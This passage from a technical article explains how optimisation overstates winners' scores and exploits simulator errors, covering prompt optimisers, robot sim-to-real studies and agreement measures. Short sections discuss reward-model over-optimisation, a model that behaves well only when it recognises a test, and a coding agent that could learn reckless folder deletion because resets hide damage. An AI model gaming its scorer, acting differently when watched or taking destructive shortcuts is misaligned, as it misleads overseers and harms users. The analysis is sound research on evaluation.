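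The winner's score can overstate its worth even when the search starts from a competent instruction. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent TREC instruction. Loops with 16 items showed an average gain of 14.8 points on their own selection sets, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

The validation scores of established prompt optimizers have the same bias. With 16 validation items, the prompts that GEPA returned for TREC appeared to gain 45.0 points but really gained 18.5. On Banking77, MIPROv2's prompts appeared to gain 5.0 points but were really 1.6 points worse. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures don't cast doubt on them. But a developer who runs either tool with a small validation set shouldn't treat the winning validation score as a forecast.

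### Can a lucky incumbent block better candidates?

Reusing the same cases may also cause the loop to reject real improvements. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it scored 70% on the selection set by luck. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% will probably score below 70% on the same cases unless it benefits from the same luck, so the loop will reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It could also help by blocking harmful rewrites that the loop would otherwise accept.

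The evidence is consistent with lock-in but doesn't establish it. With 16 items, the incumbent's score was 7.6 points too high in the first three generations and 13.6 points too high in the last ten. The measured gains from changes adopted against an already selected incumbent were 5.2 points too high, compared with 9.7 in the model with fresh cases. A smaller error is expected if the incumbent's inflated score made later changes harder to adopt.

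It is less clear that lock-in blocks real improvements. In the late generations of the loops with full held-out scoring, only 1.7% of rewrites beat the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out items. But most of those 16% were ahead by less than the standard error of the held-out test, so they may not have been real improvements.

Drawing new selection cases in every generation would prevent the incumbent's earlier luck from affecting the next comparison. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three runs. The loops with new cases adopted twice as many changes as the loops without them, but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The comparison is weak, partly because the loops with new cases had fewer usable rewrites to choose from.

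### Correcting the reported score

The most direct remedy is a larger selection set, but it requires more evaluations per candidate, so a fixed budget covers fewer candidates. After 2,250 evaluations on TREC, GEPA had collected 91 candidate prompts with 16 validation items and only nine with 256. The larger set removed the overstatement, but the real gain was about 19 points either way. MIPROv2 chose from the same proposed instructions with either set, and the larger set raised its real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

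Shrinkage reduces the reported score without further trials. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and more strongly if they are noisy. In the example with 16 equal prompts, the scores vary no more than chance would explain, so a good shrinkage estimate would pull the winner's 69% back to about 60%. Ben-Haim objects that the method requires probability distributions, which someone has to supply. If every configuration has the same number of runs and the same prior, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the developer makes the same choice with a more realistic expectation.

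Hu and Tang estimated the amount of shrinkage from each loop's own scores. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, this reduced the average overstatement of the gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. But for ordinary keep-if-better loops, the remaining bias ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points depending on the setting, because shrinkage can't detect an error that all candidates share.

A developer can detect the overstatement with a small set of items that the search never used. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the winning one on 64 such items, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number used in the search. This removed the bias and reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, and measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take a few hundred items. The items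 also have to stay unused, because comparing several finalists on them and picking the best turns them into another selection set.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to reuse fresh cases safely. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates after the search and repeatedly splits a separate pool of cases in two. One part determines how much weight each candidate gets, and the other measures performance. The result describes a selection rule applied to the shortlist, not one particular winner. In their main experiments, a candidate that scores 70% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 60%, so the reported figure is close to the shortlist's average. A developer who will release only the top candidate still needs a separate estimate for it.

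### Can stricter acceptance improve the choice?

Another approach is to adopt a change only if the evidence for it is strong. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares the usual keep-if-better rule to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on the same data and believes every positive result. PACE replaces that rule with a betting test:

1. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same cases, and ignore the cases where both succeed or both fail.
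2. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the candidate succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only the incumbent does.
3. Adopt the candidate if the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the cases run out first.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even though the test can stop at any moment. But this guarantee applies to each decision separately, so a loop that tests 100 useless candidates may still adopt up to five on average. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee holds only for one fixed candidate tested on fresh cases, not for the best of several candidates or for reused cases.

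Shawn tried PACE on small Qwen2.5 models. In runs where no large improvement was available, the keep-if-better rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them showed no benefit on 120 fresh questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under this rule. PACE adopted fewer than one change per run and kept accuracy near its starting level. These runs favour cautious rules, because rejecting every change would have worked as well as PACE. In runs with one planted improvement worth 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average and the keep-if-better rule gained all 18, although 17% of the changes that rule adopted were harmful.

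Hu and Tang found a similar trade-off when they compared acceptance rules one decision at a time, with fresh cases for each. With 16 cases, the average keep-if-better decision lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points. The average PACE decision raised it by just 0.02 points, mostly because PACE almost never adopted a candidate. A candidate needs at least eight more wins than losses to pass, which is rare with 16 cases. A threshold based on how much rewrites had helped in pilot runs did better, with an average gain of 0.28 points.

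These advantages disappeared over complete runs that reused their cases. In the pre-registered study with 16 items, loops with the pilot-based threshold finished 2.1 points below the keep-if-better loops. Select-then-confirm, which chooses a candidate on half the cases and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half, finished 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, but neither suggested an improvement. A conventional significance test did clearly worse on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points of real gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. Hu and Tang suggest that an incumbent's inflated score may already make it hard to replace under the keep-if-better rule, so a stricter rule adds little. They don't recommend any of the rules they tested as a general remedy.

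Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, change how past records are used to choose a policy for who should receive which treatment. They point out that existing corrections make the evaluation of a chosen policy more accurate but can't find a better policy. They evaluate a new policy by giving more weight to records in which a person received a treatment that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. If the two policies differ greatly, a few records carry most of the weight and the estimate is very noisy.

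Their method therefore balances the expected improvement against the expected z-score, which is the estimated improvement divided by its standard error. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the existing one and makes a small improvement that a later test is likely to confirm. Policies with larger expected improvements have lower expected z-scores, and the decision-maker chooses a point between the two extremes. In simulation studies, the method found improvements that passed the later test in cases where ordinary optimization did not. Someone choosing a system prompt this way would pick a modest change with a gain that the available trials could verify. The drawback is that a larger improvement may go unused because it would be too hard to confirm.

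### Fresh simulated cases and mismatch

If we drop the assumption that the simulator is faithful, the winner's measured score can differ from its real value for two reasons:

Ŝ(θ̂) − V(θ̂) = [Ŝ(θ̂) − S(θ̂)] + δ(θ̂)

The bracketed term is the luck in the winner's score. Retesting the winner on new simulated cases, drawn after the choice, gives a score in which this error averages zero, but it leaves the discrepancy δ(θ̂) unchanged. In the earlier example of five customer-service configurations, B had a true simulated score of 86% and a real success rate of 65%. If B won the search with a lucky 90%, a large fresh test would lower this to 86%, still 21 points above its real success rate.

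Researchers often overlook this bias when they use a fitted model in place of real outcomes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys papers that use such models to estimate how well a new policy would perform. In 25 of them (47%), the estimate was defended on the grounds that the model predicts accurately. The paper shows that neither accuracy nor good calibration rules out false gains, and that training a separate evaluation model on held-out data doesn't either, even if all the data came from a randomised trial.

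## How does a search come to exploit a simulator's errors?

Unlimited simulated runs would remove the random noise from each score but not the simulator's error, δ(θ). The search would still maximise S(θ) = V(θ) + δ(θ), where V(θ) is the configuration's true value. A configuration can therefore win because it is good or because the simulator scores it too high, and the scores alone don't show which. A search can exploit this error without any intention to cheat, because a program that keeps whatever scores higher will also keep changes that only increase δ.

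### Why the winner's discrepancy is larger than average

Suppose a simulator is right about 999 of 1,000 configurations and overrates the remaining one by 40 points. Its average error is 0.04 points, and a developer who checked its scores for 50 random configurations against real results would miss the overrated one 95% of the time. But a search that scores all 1,000 will choose the overrated one unless another configuration is actually more than 40 points better.

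The same thing happens on a smaller scale if every configuration has a modest discrepancy. Suppose that real values and discrepancies vary independently and normally across K configurations, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_δ. The calculation for lucky winners in the previous section then applies, with discrepancy in place of luck. On average, the winner's discrepancy exceeds that of a typical configuration by

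κ(K) · σ_δ² / √(σ_V² + σ_δ²)

For 1,000 configurations, κ is 3.24. If σ_δ is 3 points and σ_V is 6, the winner's discrepancy is 4.3 points above average. If σ_V is only 2 points, as it might be late in a search when all the remaining candidates are fairly good, the winner's discrepancy rises to 8.1 points above average. The winner is then actually 3.6 points better than the average candidate, while the best candidate is 6.5 points better.

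### An accurate model that promises a false gain

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, from the previous section, proves that accuracy on typical cases does not prevent a search from exploiting a simulator's errors. In its first construction, a decision-maker chooses a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The real outcome rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to a maximum y_max at t₀, then falls linearly to 0 at t = 1. The decision-maker has unlimited noise-free data, spread evenly over all levels, and fits a straight line through the origin. Least squares gives this line a slope of (1 + t₀) · y_max/2.

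Because the fitted line always rises, t = 1 looks best. The line predicts an outcome of (1 + t₀) · y_max/2 there, but the real outcome is zero. If t₀ = 1 − ε, the line's mean squared error is ε(4 − ε) · y_max²/12, which approaches zero as ε shrinks, yet the line still predicts a gain at t = 1 that does not exist.

With y_max = 100 and t₀ = 0.99, for example, the line is within 1.5 points of the truth for 99% of levels. At t = 1 it predicts 99.5, but the real outcome is 0. Choosing t = 0.99 would have given 100. Fitting a second line to separate data doesn't help, since it would be the same line. A coarse calibration check, which compares average predictions with average outcomes, would barely show the problem, because the top tenth of predictions is only 3.6 points too high on average, even though the top hundredth is 49 points too high.

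A straight line can't represent the sudden drop, but the paper's other construction shows that a model that could represent the truth can also go wrong. Refugees go to location A or B, and the outcome is b times a personal characteristic x in both places. In the past, almost everyone went to B, so it is hard to tell from the data whether x has a general effect or one that exists only in B. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then predicts that people with negative x would do better in A, with an average gain of about 0.2b from sending them there, but the real gain is zero. A developer whose records come almost entirely from one configuration faces a similar problem.

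The paper also simulated a realistic placement problem with 43 locations and 33,000 past cases, designed so that no reassignment could raise expected employment. The method from a 2018 study of refugee placement still predicted gains of around 60%. This doesn't show that the real placement scheme is useless, and the researchers behind the 2018 study have since estimated its benefit without relying on predicted outcomes.

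### Robots that slid along walls

A robot can learn to exploit an error in a physical simulator. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong et al., 2019) studied robots trained to navigate in Habitat, a 3D simulator. When a simulated robot hit an obstacle, it slid along the surface, whereas the real robot stopped. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end, so sliding around a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall, and robots learned to take these shortcuts.

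The team scanned a real room with three layouts of cardboard obstacles and ran nine navigation models on the same routes in the scan and in the room. They did 405 runs in simulation and 405 on the real robot, which took about 40 hours. Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, almost all the models succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

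The team then tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of motor noise, while keeping the navigation models and the real runs the same. The best combination kept the competition's zero noise and turned sliding off. This raised the correlation for success to 0.844. For a measure that also rewards short paths, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. The table gives the path-efficiency scores, from 0 to 1, of the three models that scored highest with sliding on.

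| Input to the model | Trained with sliding | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | No | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Colour camera | Yes | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth estimated from colour | Yes | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The faulty simulator gave the top score to the model that performed best in reality, but only by 0.01. Turning sliding off widened the lead to 0.06. Across all nine models, the faulty simulator overrated those trained with sliding by 0.16 on average and the others by 0.08. This fits the idea that some models had learned during training to exploit the error, although the two groups also trained with different amounts of motor noise.

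The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 settings using the same nine models and real runs on which they reported the 0.844. The case for removing sliding doesn't depend on that number, because the real robot doesn't slide. The noise result is more surprising, since real motors are noisy. The team suggests that its noise model may not match real conditions. If so, adding noise to make the simulator more realistic made it less useful.

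Newer robot simulators can do much better. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results on picking up objects and results from 752 real picking tasks. But such a figure applies to the policies the researchers compared. A developer who then searches for the policy with the highest simulated score may find one that the simulator overrates far more than any of those.

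### Overfitting to a family of simulators

One remedy is to train on many versions of a simulator, with randomly drawn masses, friction and delays, so that a policy can't rely on the errors of a single version. Muratore and colleagues show that a policy can still become over-fitted to the versions drawn. Let J(θ) be a policy's average result over all possible versions and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over n random ones. They define the simulation optimisation bias as

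E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where each maximum is over all policies. The bias is never negative, for the same reason that a winner's score tends to be too high, and it shrinks as n grows. In an illustrative problem, someone has to set a catapult's spring to keep the average flight as low as possible without knowing whether the catapult is on Mars or Venus. With 30 random draws, the best setting promised an average height about 0.9 metres lower than any setting could really achieve.

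Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because it involves infinitely many simulators. Muratore and colleagues instead estimate how much better another policy could do, and use the estimate to decide when to stop training:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of random simulators.
2. Draw a new set and continue training from the candidate, which gives a reference policy. Repeat this with several sets.
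3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on that reference's simulators, with the same starting positions and sensor noise, and record the reference's lead.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average lead. Stop if it is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise start again with more simulators.

If the candidate relies heavily on quirks of the simulators it trained on, the reference policies will clearly beat it on the simulators they trained on. The gap tends to overstate how much worse the candidate is, because each reference has the advantage of being tested on simulators it trained on.

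The team tested the method on two real balancing devices. Policies trained on a single standard simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but in reality they succeeded in two of 40 trials on one device and none of ten on the other. Policies from the new method and from an older one mostly worked. The older method also randomised the simulator but had no such stopping rule, so the experiment supports randomisation more strongly than it supports the estimate.

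The estimate also assumes that reality falls within the range of simulators the developer might draw, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee. If every simulator in that range lets robots slide along walls, the candidate and the references will all learn to slide. The references then won't outperform the candidate, so the estimate won't reveal the error.

### Over-optimised reward models

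A search can exploit errors in the scorer. Many language models are trained to score well on a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people would prefer. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when this training goes too far. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

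When they simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from those of the original model, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. Because the "human" was also a model, the study had a cheap and consistent standard of truth, but it couldn't show where the peak would lie for real people.

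Researchers later tried using several reward models at once, much as roboticists randomise physics. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that this reduced the exploitation but did not eliminate it, because the reward models shared some errors. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation might also explain why the winning method for deception in Chen and colleagues' search did no better in held-out conversations than one from the middle of the leaderboard. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also have a large δ, a case covered in a later section.

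### How small errors grow over a long interaction

A simulator can be nearly right at every step and badly wrong about a whole conversation. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong it can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for a system that moves from state to state and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε_R be the largest error in the simulator's expected reward for any state. For each state, add up the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of every possible next state, and let ε_T be the largest such total. If each further step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, then for any fixed policy

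|V − S| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ · ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective number of steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the part of the bound due to transition errors grows with the square of this number, so these errors matter more than errors in the reward.

For long interactions the original bound is too pessimistic, because it can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap. If the simulator misplaces at most a share p = ε_T/2 of the probability at each step, the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − p)ᵗ. With H equally weighted steps and correct rewards, the total reward can be wrong by at most

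H − (1 − (1 − p)ᴴ)/p

The table shows the largest possible errors for p = 1%. The last column applies to tasks with a single pass-or-fail result at the end, and follows from the overlap after H steps.

| Steps, H | Error in total reward, original bound | Error in total reward, improved bound | Error in final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% of maximum | 4.4% of maximum | 9.6 points |
| 50 | 24.5% | 21.0% | 39.5 points |
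| 100 | 49.5% | 36.6% | 63.4 points |
| 200 | 99.5% | 56.7% | 86.6 points |

Suppose simulated customers never leave a conversation, but 1% of real customers leave at every turn. If an assistant earns one point for each turn with the customer still present, it earns 100 points over 100 turns in simulation but only 63.4 on average with real customers. This gap of 36.6 points is the largest error that the improved bound allows.

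Such an error can also change which configuration ranks first. Suppose one prompt resolves 80% of simulated cases in five turns, while another resolves 90% in 40 turns. If 1% of the remaining real customers leave at each turn, the real rates are about 76% and 60%. A search that rewards only simulated success would favour the long conversations, where the simulator is most wrong.

These are worst cases, and real errors may cancel or a system may recover from them. But the lemma requires ε_T to hold in every state, whereas developers usually measure a simulator's error only on the states in their data. A second version of the lemma in the survey therefore adds a term for how far the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data, a difference that optimisation tends to increase. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues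 that, since the known bounds can't be tightened much further, progress has to come from changing the simulator's training objective.

### Does it matter that a simulator allows resets?

Even if a simulator's predictions are perfect, a search can also benefit from things that the simulator allows but reality doesn't. Vandergrift and colleagues distinguish two uses of a simulator. Researchers can try to solve the simulator, which means getting the best result inside it, or they can use it as a proxy for learning in deployment, where an algorithm has to learn from one continuous stream of real experience. The paper argues that researchers often claim the second goal but use methods that suit only the first.

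One example is a thought experiment about tuning Rainbow, a learning algorithm with 25 settings. A researcher tries several values of the important settings, restarting the simulated game for each and letting the algorithm play a million steps. The researcher then keeps the best values, discards the other trials and reports a new run. The reported result does not count the discarded trials, but they would count against an algorithm learning in deployment.

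The choice of score can also hide poor performance during learning. In one of their experiments, an algorithm reached a high score and then deteriorated as it continued to learn. Someone solving a simulator can save the best version and ignore the decline, but the same run is a failure for someone who plans to let the algorithm keep learning in deployment. The researchers recommend judging algorithms meant for that use by the rewards they earn throughout learning, so that rewards lost to exploration count against them.

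This objection is strong if the product keeps learning after release, such as a ranking system that updates itself from each day's clicks. The developer is then choosing a way of learning, and its early mistakes will affect real users. The objection is much weaker if the developer ships a finished system, such as an assistant with a fixed model and prompt. The prompts that failed in the simulator never reached a customer, so discarding them hides no harm to customers. Vandergrift and colleagues set aside the case where a developer trains a system in a realistic simulator and then deploys it, and they accept that solving the simulator is a legitimate step in that process.

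Resets can still mislead the developer of a finished system if they affect how the system behaves. For example, if a coding agent starts each simulated task with a fresh copy of the files, deleting the wrong folder can make it fail at most one task. A search may therefore favour a configuration that takes reckless shortcuts, even though a folder deleted on a customer's computer would stay deleted. The developer can keep the resets between trials, but the score has to count the damage done within each trial.

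## How is agreement between simulator and reality measured?

Developers check how far they can trust a simulator by running several configurations both in the simulator and in reality, then comparing the results. Much of the published evidence comes from robotics, where researchers compare policies (the programs that choose a robot's movements). They often summarise the comparison as a correlation, which can be nearly perfect even if the simulator leads them to choose the wrong policy.

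### Validity for a purpose

A simulator can be valid for one purpose but not another, so the developer first has to decide what it is for. Predicting how well one configuration will perform requires a small discrepancy between its simulated and real results. Ranking candidates only requires that the discrepancies don't change their order. Picking the best candidate requires even less, because the order of the others doesn't matter.

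A simulator used to find failures needs to fail on the same cases as reality, not just at the same rate. If both had a success rate of 70% but failed on entirely different cases, a developer who studied the simulated failures would fix the wrong problems.

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, applies the same principle. It allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence if they can show that their tools are credible. It lists five properties to assess: what the tool can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training and experience its users need, and whether it is fit for the purpose. Manufacturers must document the tool's scope and limits and validate it against physical tests. A tool that accurately reproduces braking on a dry motorway could therefore still be unfit as evidence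 of how a vehicle responds to pedestrians at night.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose a developer has simulated scores S₁ to S_K and real values V₁ to V_K for K configurations. The mean bias error is the average discrepancy:

MBE = (1/K) · Σ (Sᵢ − Vᵢ)

The mean signed error shows whether the simulator is too optimistic overall. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so some studies report the mean absolute error instead, which ignores the signs.

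The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line:

r = Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)(Vᵢ − V̄) / √(Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ (Vᵢ − V̄)²)

where S̄ and V̄ are the averages. Adding 20 points to every simulated score leaves r unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted levels are right.

The Spearman correlation uses only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between a configuration's simulated rank and its real rank, and there are no ties, then

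ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ dᵢ² / (K(K² − 1))

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They point out that Pearson's r can be low even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly, because the relationship may be a curve. It can also change drastically through noise alone if the policies perform similarly. Spearman's ρ treats swapping two nearly equal policies as just as bad as swapping a good one with a poor one. MMRV instead weights each mistake by the real difference:

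violation(i, j) = |Vᵢ − Vⱼ| if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/K) · Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

The formula finds the worst mistake involving each configuration, then averages these mistakes. A score of zero means every pair is in the right order.

The table applies the measures to the five invented customer-service configurations from the first section. The simulator ranked B first, although A did better in reality, 72% to 65%.

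| Measure | All five | Only A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias error | 9.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | 0.028 | 0.047 |
| Real loss from choosing B | 7 points | 7 points |

Across all five configurations, the Pearson correlation is 0.97 and the MMRV is only 0.028. These values would look excellent in a published evaluation, but the company still chooses the wrong configuration. The simulator's only ranking mistake is the order of A and B, a violation of 0.07. The MMRV is small because it averages 0.07 for A, 0.07 for B and zero for each of the other three configurations.

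It is possible to work backwards from MMRV to the worst possible loss. If the simulator has a single winner and it isn't the truly best configuration, those two are in the wrong order, so each has a maximum violation at least as large as the real loss. Therefore

real loss ≤ K · MMRV / 2

In the example, the limit is 5 × 0.028/2 = 0.07, or 7 points, which is exactly what the company loses. With 20 configurations, the same MMRV would allow a loss of up to 28 points. A researcher who has the real results can also report the loss itself, which is a more direct answer to the developer's question.

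### Weak candidates and small samples

The correlation is so high because it includes D and E, the two poor configurations. The company would never have released either, but they widen the range of scores, and almost any simulator can distinguish a 25% success rate from a 70% one. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.43, although the simulator and the configuration it selects stay the same.

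Suppose more generally that discrepancies vary independently of real values, with standard deviations σ_δ and σ_V. Over a large number of candidates, the correlation is then

r = σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_δ²)

If σ_δ is 3 points, the correlation is 0.98 when the real values have a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.89 when it is 6, and 0.55 when it is 2. The simulator is equally inaccurate in all three cases. A developer choosing between good candidates late in a search is usually closest to the last case, while a published correlation may come from the first.

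Some robotics studies deliberately include weak candidates. Li, Hsu and colleagues compared six policies, three of which were versions of one policy, RT-1, from the start of training, 15% of the way through and the end. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, also report a strong correlation across several stages of training. Comparing stages of training is a sensible test for someone who wants to monitor training, but it reveals less about whether the simulator can distinguish between two finished policies.

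Most studies also compare very few policies. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 8,500 human preferences between pairs of simulated robot videos, but the videos came from only six policies. More videos make each policy's score more precise without showing whether the simulator would rank a seventh policy correctly.

With five candidates, a random ranking has a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the real ranking about 12% of the time. Pearson correlations are also uncertain. The usual approximate 95% interval is tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(K − 3)), where K is the number of candidates. For r = 0.97 and five candidates, it runs from 0.61 to 0.998. This interval also assumes that the candidates are a random sample of the ones the developer cares about, which is rarely true.

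Noise in the real trials, by contrast, can make a good simulator look poor. Suppose several policies have true success rates of around 50%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If researchers run each policy 20 times on the real robot, the measured rates have a standard error of about 11 points. Even a perfect simulator would then have an expected correlation of only about 0.58 with the measured results.

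### Robot policies in physics simulators

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments, to test policies trained on real robot data. They adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it closely followed the real arm's recorded movements. They pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects instead of trying to copy the real rooms exactly, and adjusted the colours of the objects and the arm to match the real ones.

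The team ran about 1,500 evaluation episodes. The table gives averages over three task groups for one type of robot: picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers.

| Way of ranking the six policies | Pearson correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions | 0.308 | 0.375 |
| SIMPLER with randomised appearance | 0.778 | 0.143 |
| SIMPLER with matched appearance | 0.924 | 0.056 |

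The method in the first row is a common way to choose between models in machine learning, but it was a poor guide here. SIMPLER was much better, although its results varied by task. On the task of moving objects, its MMRV was 0.111. With six policies, an MMRV of that size is consistent with losing up to 33 points by choosing the policy that did best in simulation, though the actual loss may have been far smaller or zero.

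Making only part of the scene more realistic could worsen the MMRV. In a test with three policies on the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching. Matching the background and the drawer but not the robot arm raised it to 0.142, even though simulated success rates moved slightly closer to the real ones. Matching all three lowered it to 0.050. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that policies perform badly when parts of a scene look inconsistent. One policy, Octo-Base, never picked up the can with the unadjusted arm colours, but did so 29.3% of the time with one of the adjusted versions.

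That sensitivity also appeared on the real robot. When the team wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again fell more than that of a policy that had been less sensitive in simulation. The simulator also helped predict which other changes would cause failures. Unfamiliar patterned table surfaces reduced success by an average of 25% in reality and 24% in simulation, compared with 4% and 2% for plain colours.

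A simulator that correlates well with reality in one study may not in another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on nine tabletop tasks, using five newer vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was only 0.402. This doesn't contradict SIMPLER's original result, because the robot, tasks and policies were all different from those in the original study.

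The researchers varied four aspects of the tasks: lighting and image quality, object positions, the wording of the instructions, and the objects themselves. They ran each policy 20 times in simulation and five times in reality for every combination of task and type of change. The table shows which policy came first.

| What changed | Best in reality | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
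| Lighting and image quality | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
| Positions | π0.5 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
| Wording | π0.5 | π0.5 | π0.5 | π0.5 |
| Objects | π0.5 | π0.5 | not tested | π0.5 |
| Average Spearman correlation | | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| Average MMRV | | 0.060 | 0.128 | 0.030 |

REALM agreed best with reality on both averages. But a developer who only wanted the best policy would have made the same four choices with VLA-Arena as with REALM, including the same mistake. Always choosing π0.5 without running any simulation would also have been right three times out of four.

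The real results are uncertain because each policy has only 45 real runs for each type of change, five on each of nine tasks. A success rate near 50% therefore has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, much larger than the difference between the average MMRVs of REALM and VLA-Arena, which is equivalent to 3 points.

REALM had a clearer advantage at finding failures. To compare patterns of failure, the researchers calculated a sensitivity for each policy and each type of change:

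sensitivity = (highest success rate − success rate under this change) / (highest success rate − lowest success rate)

The scores use each policy's highest and lowest rates across the four types of change, so the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. On the real robot, new objects averaged 1.00, new positions 0.68, new wording 0.24, and changes to lighting and image quality 0.01. REALM produced the same order. In VLA-Arena, new positions were the most harmful at 1.00, and new objects averaged only 0.30. VLA-Arena ranked all five policies perfectly when the wording changed, but a developer using it to find weaknesses would have worried more about new positions than new objects.

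Agreement also depends on how researchers prepare the policies. Training them briefly on demonstrations from REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875, even though some policies became less successful on some tasks. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With 20, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no extra training, perhaps because the policies adapted too closely to the simulated tasks. The researchers chose ten after testing several amounts against the same real results, so the improvement may be smaller on new policies.

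*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that automatically builds a simulated scene from a single video. Across five types of policy and seven tasks, the average Pearson correlation was 0.911 and the MMRV was 0.018. The correlation was more than 0.59 higher than that of an earlier system, PolaRiS, when the policies were not trained on simulated data for either system. PolaRiS normally includes such training, so the comparison leaves out part of its intended method.

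### Does image quality show which rankings to trust?

In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to choose between two policies for a two-armed robot with a camera on each wrist. They reconstructed three real scenes from video and tested a separate pair of policies on each of three tasks: moving a cup, putting tape in a box and putting a pen in a box. Each policy had 20 real runs and 80 simulated runs per scene. The simulation results identified the policy with the higher real success rate in eight of nine comparisons.

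The exception was the cup task in one scene. The first policy succeeded in eight of 20 real runs (40%) and the second in seven of 20 (35%), but their simulated success rates were 37.5% and 73.75%. The simulated rate was close to the real one for the first policy but almost 39 percentage points too high for the second. Because the real results differed by only one success, they can't establish which policy was better.

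One of the eight correct choices was just as fragile, because the two policies scored 15 and 14 successes out of 80 in simulation on the tape task with another robot. The nine comparisons also involved only three different pairs of policies, so eight out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds. The simulator predicted the success rates themselves poorly, with a mean absolute error of 31.4 percentage points.

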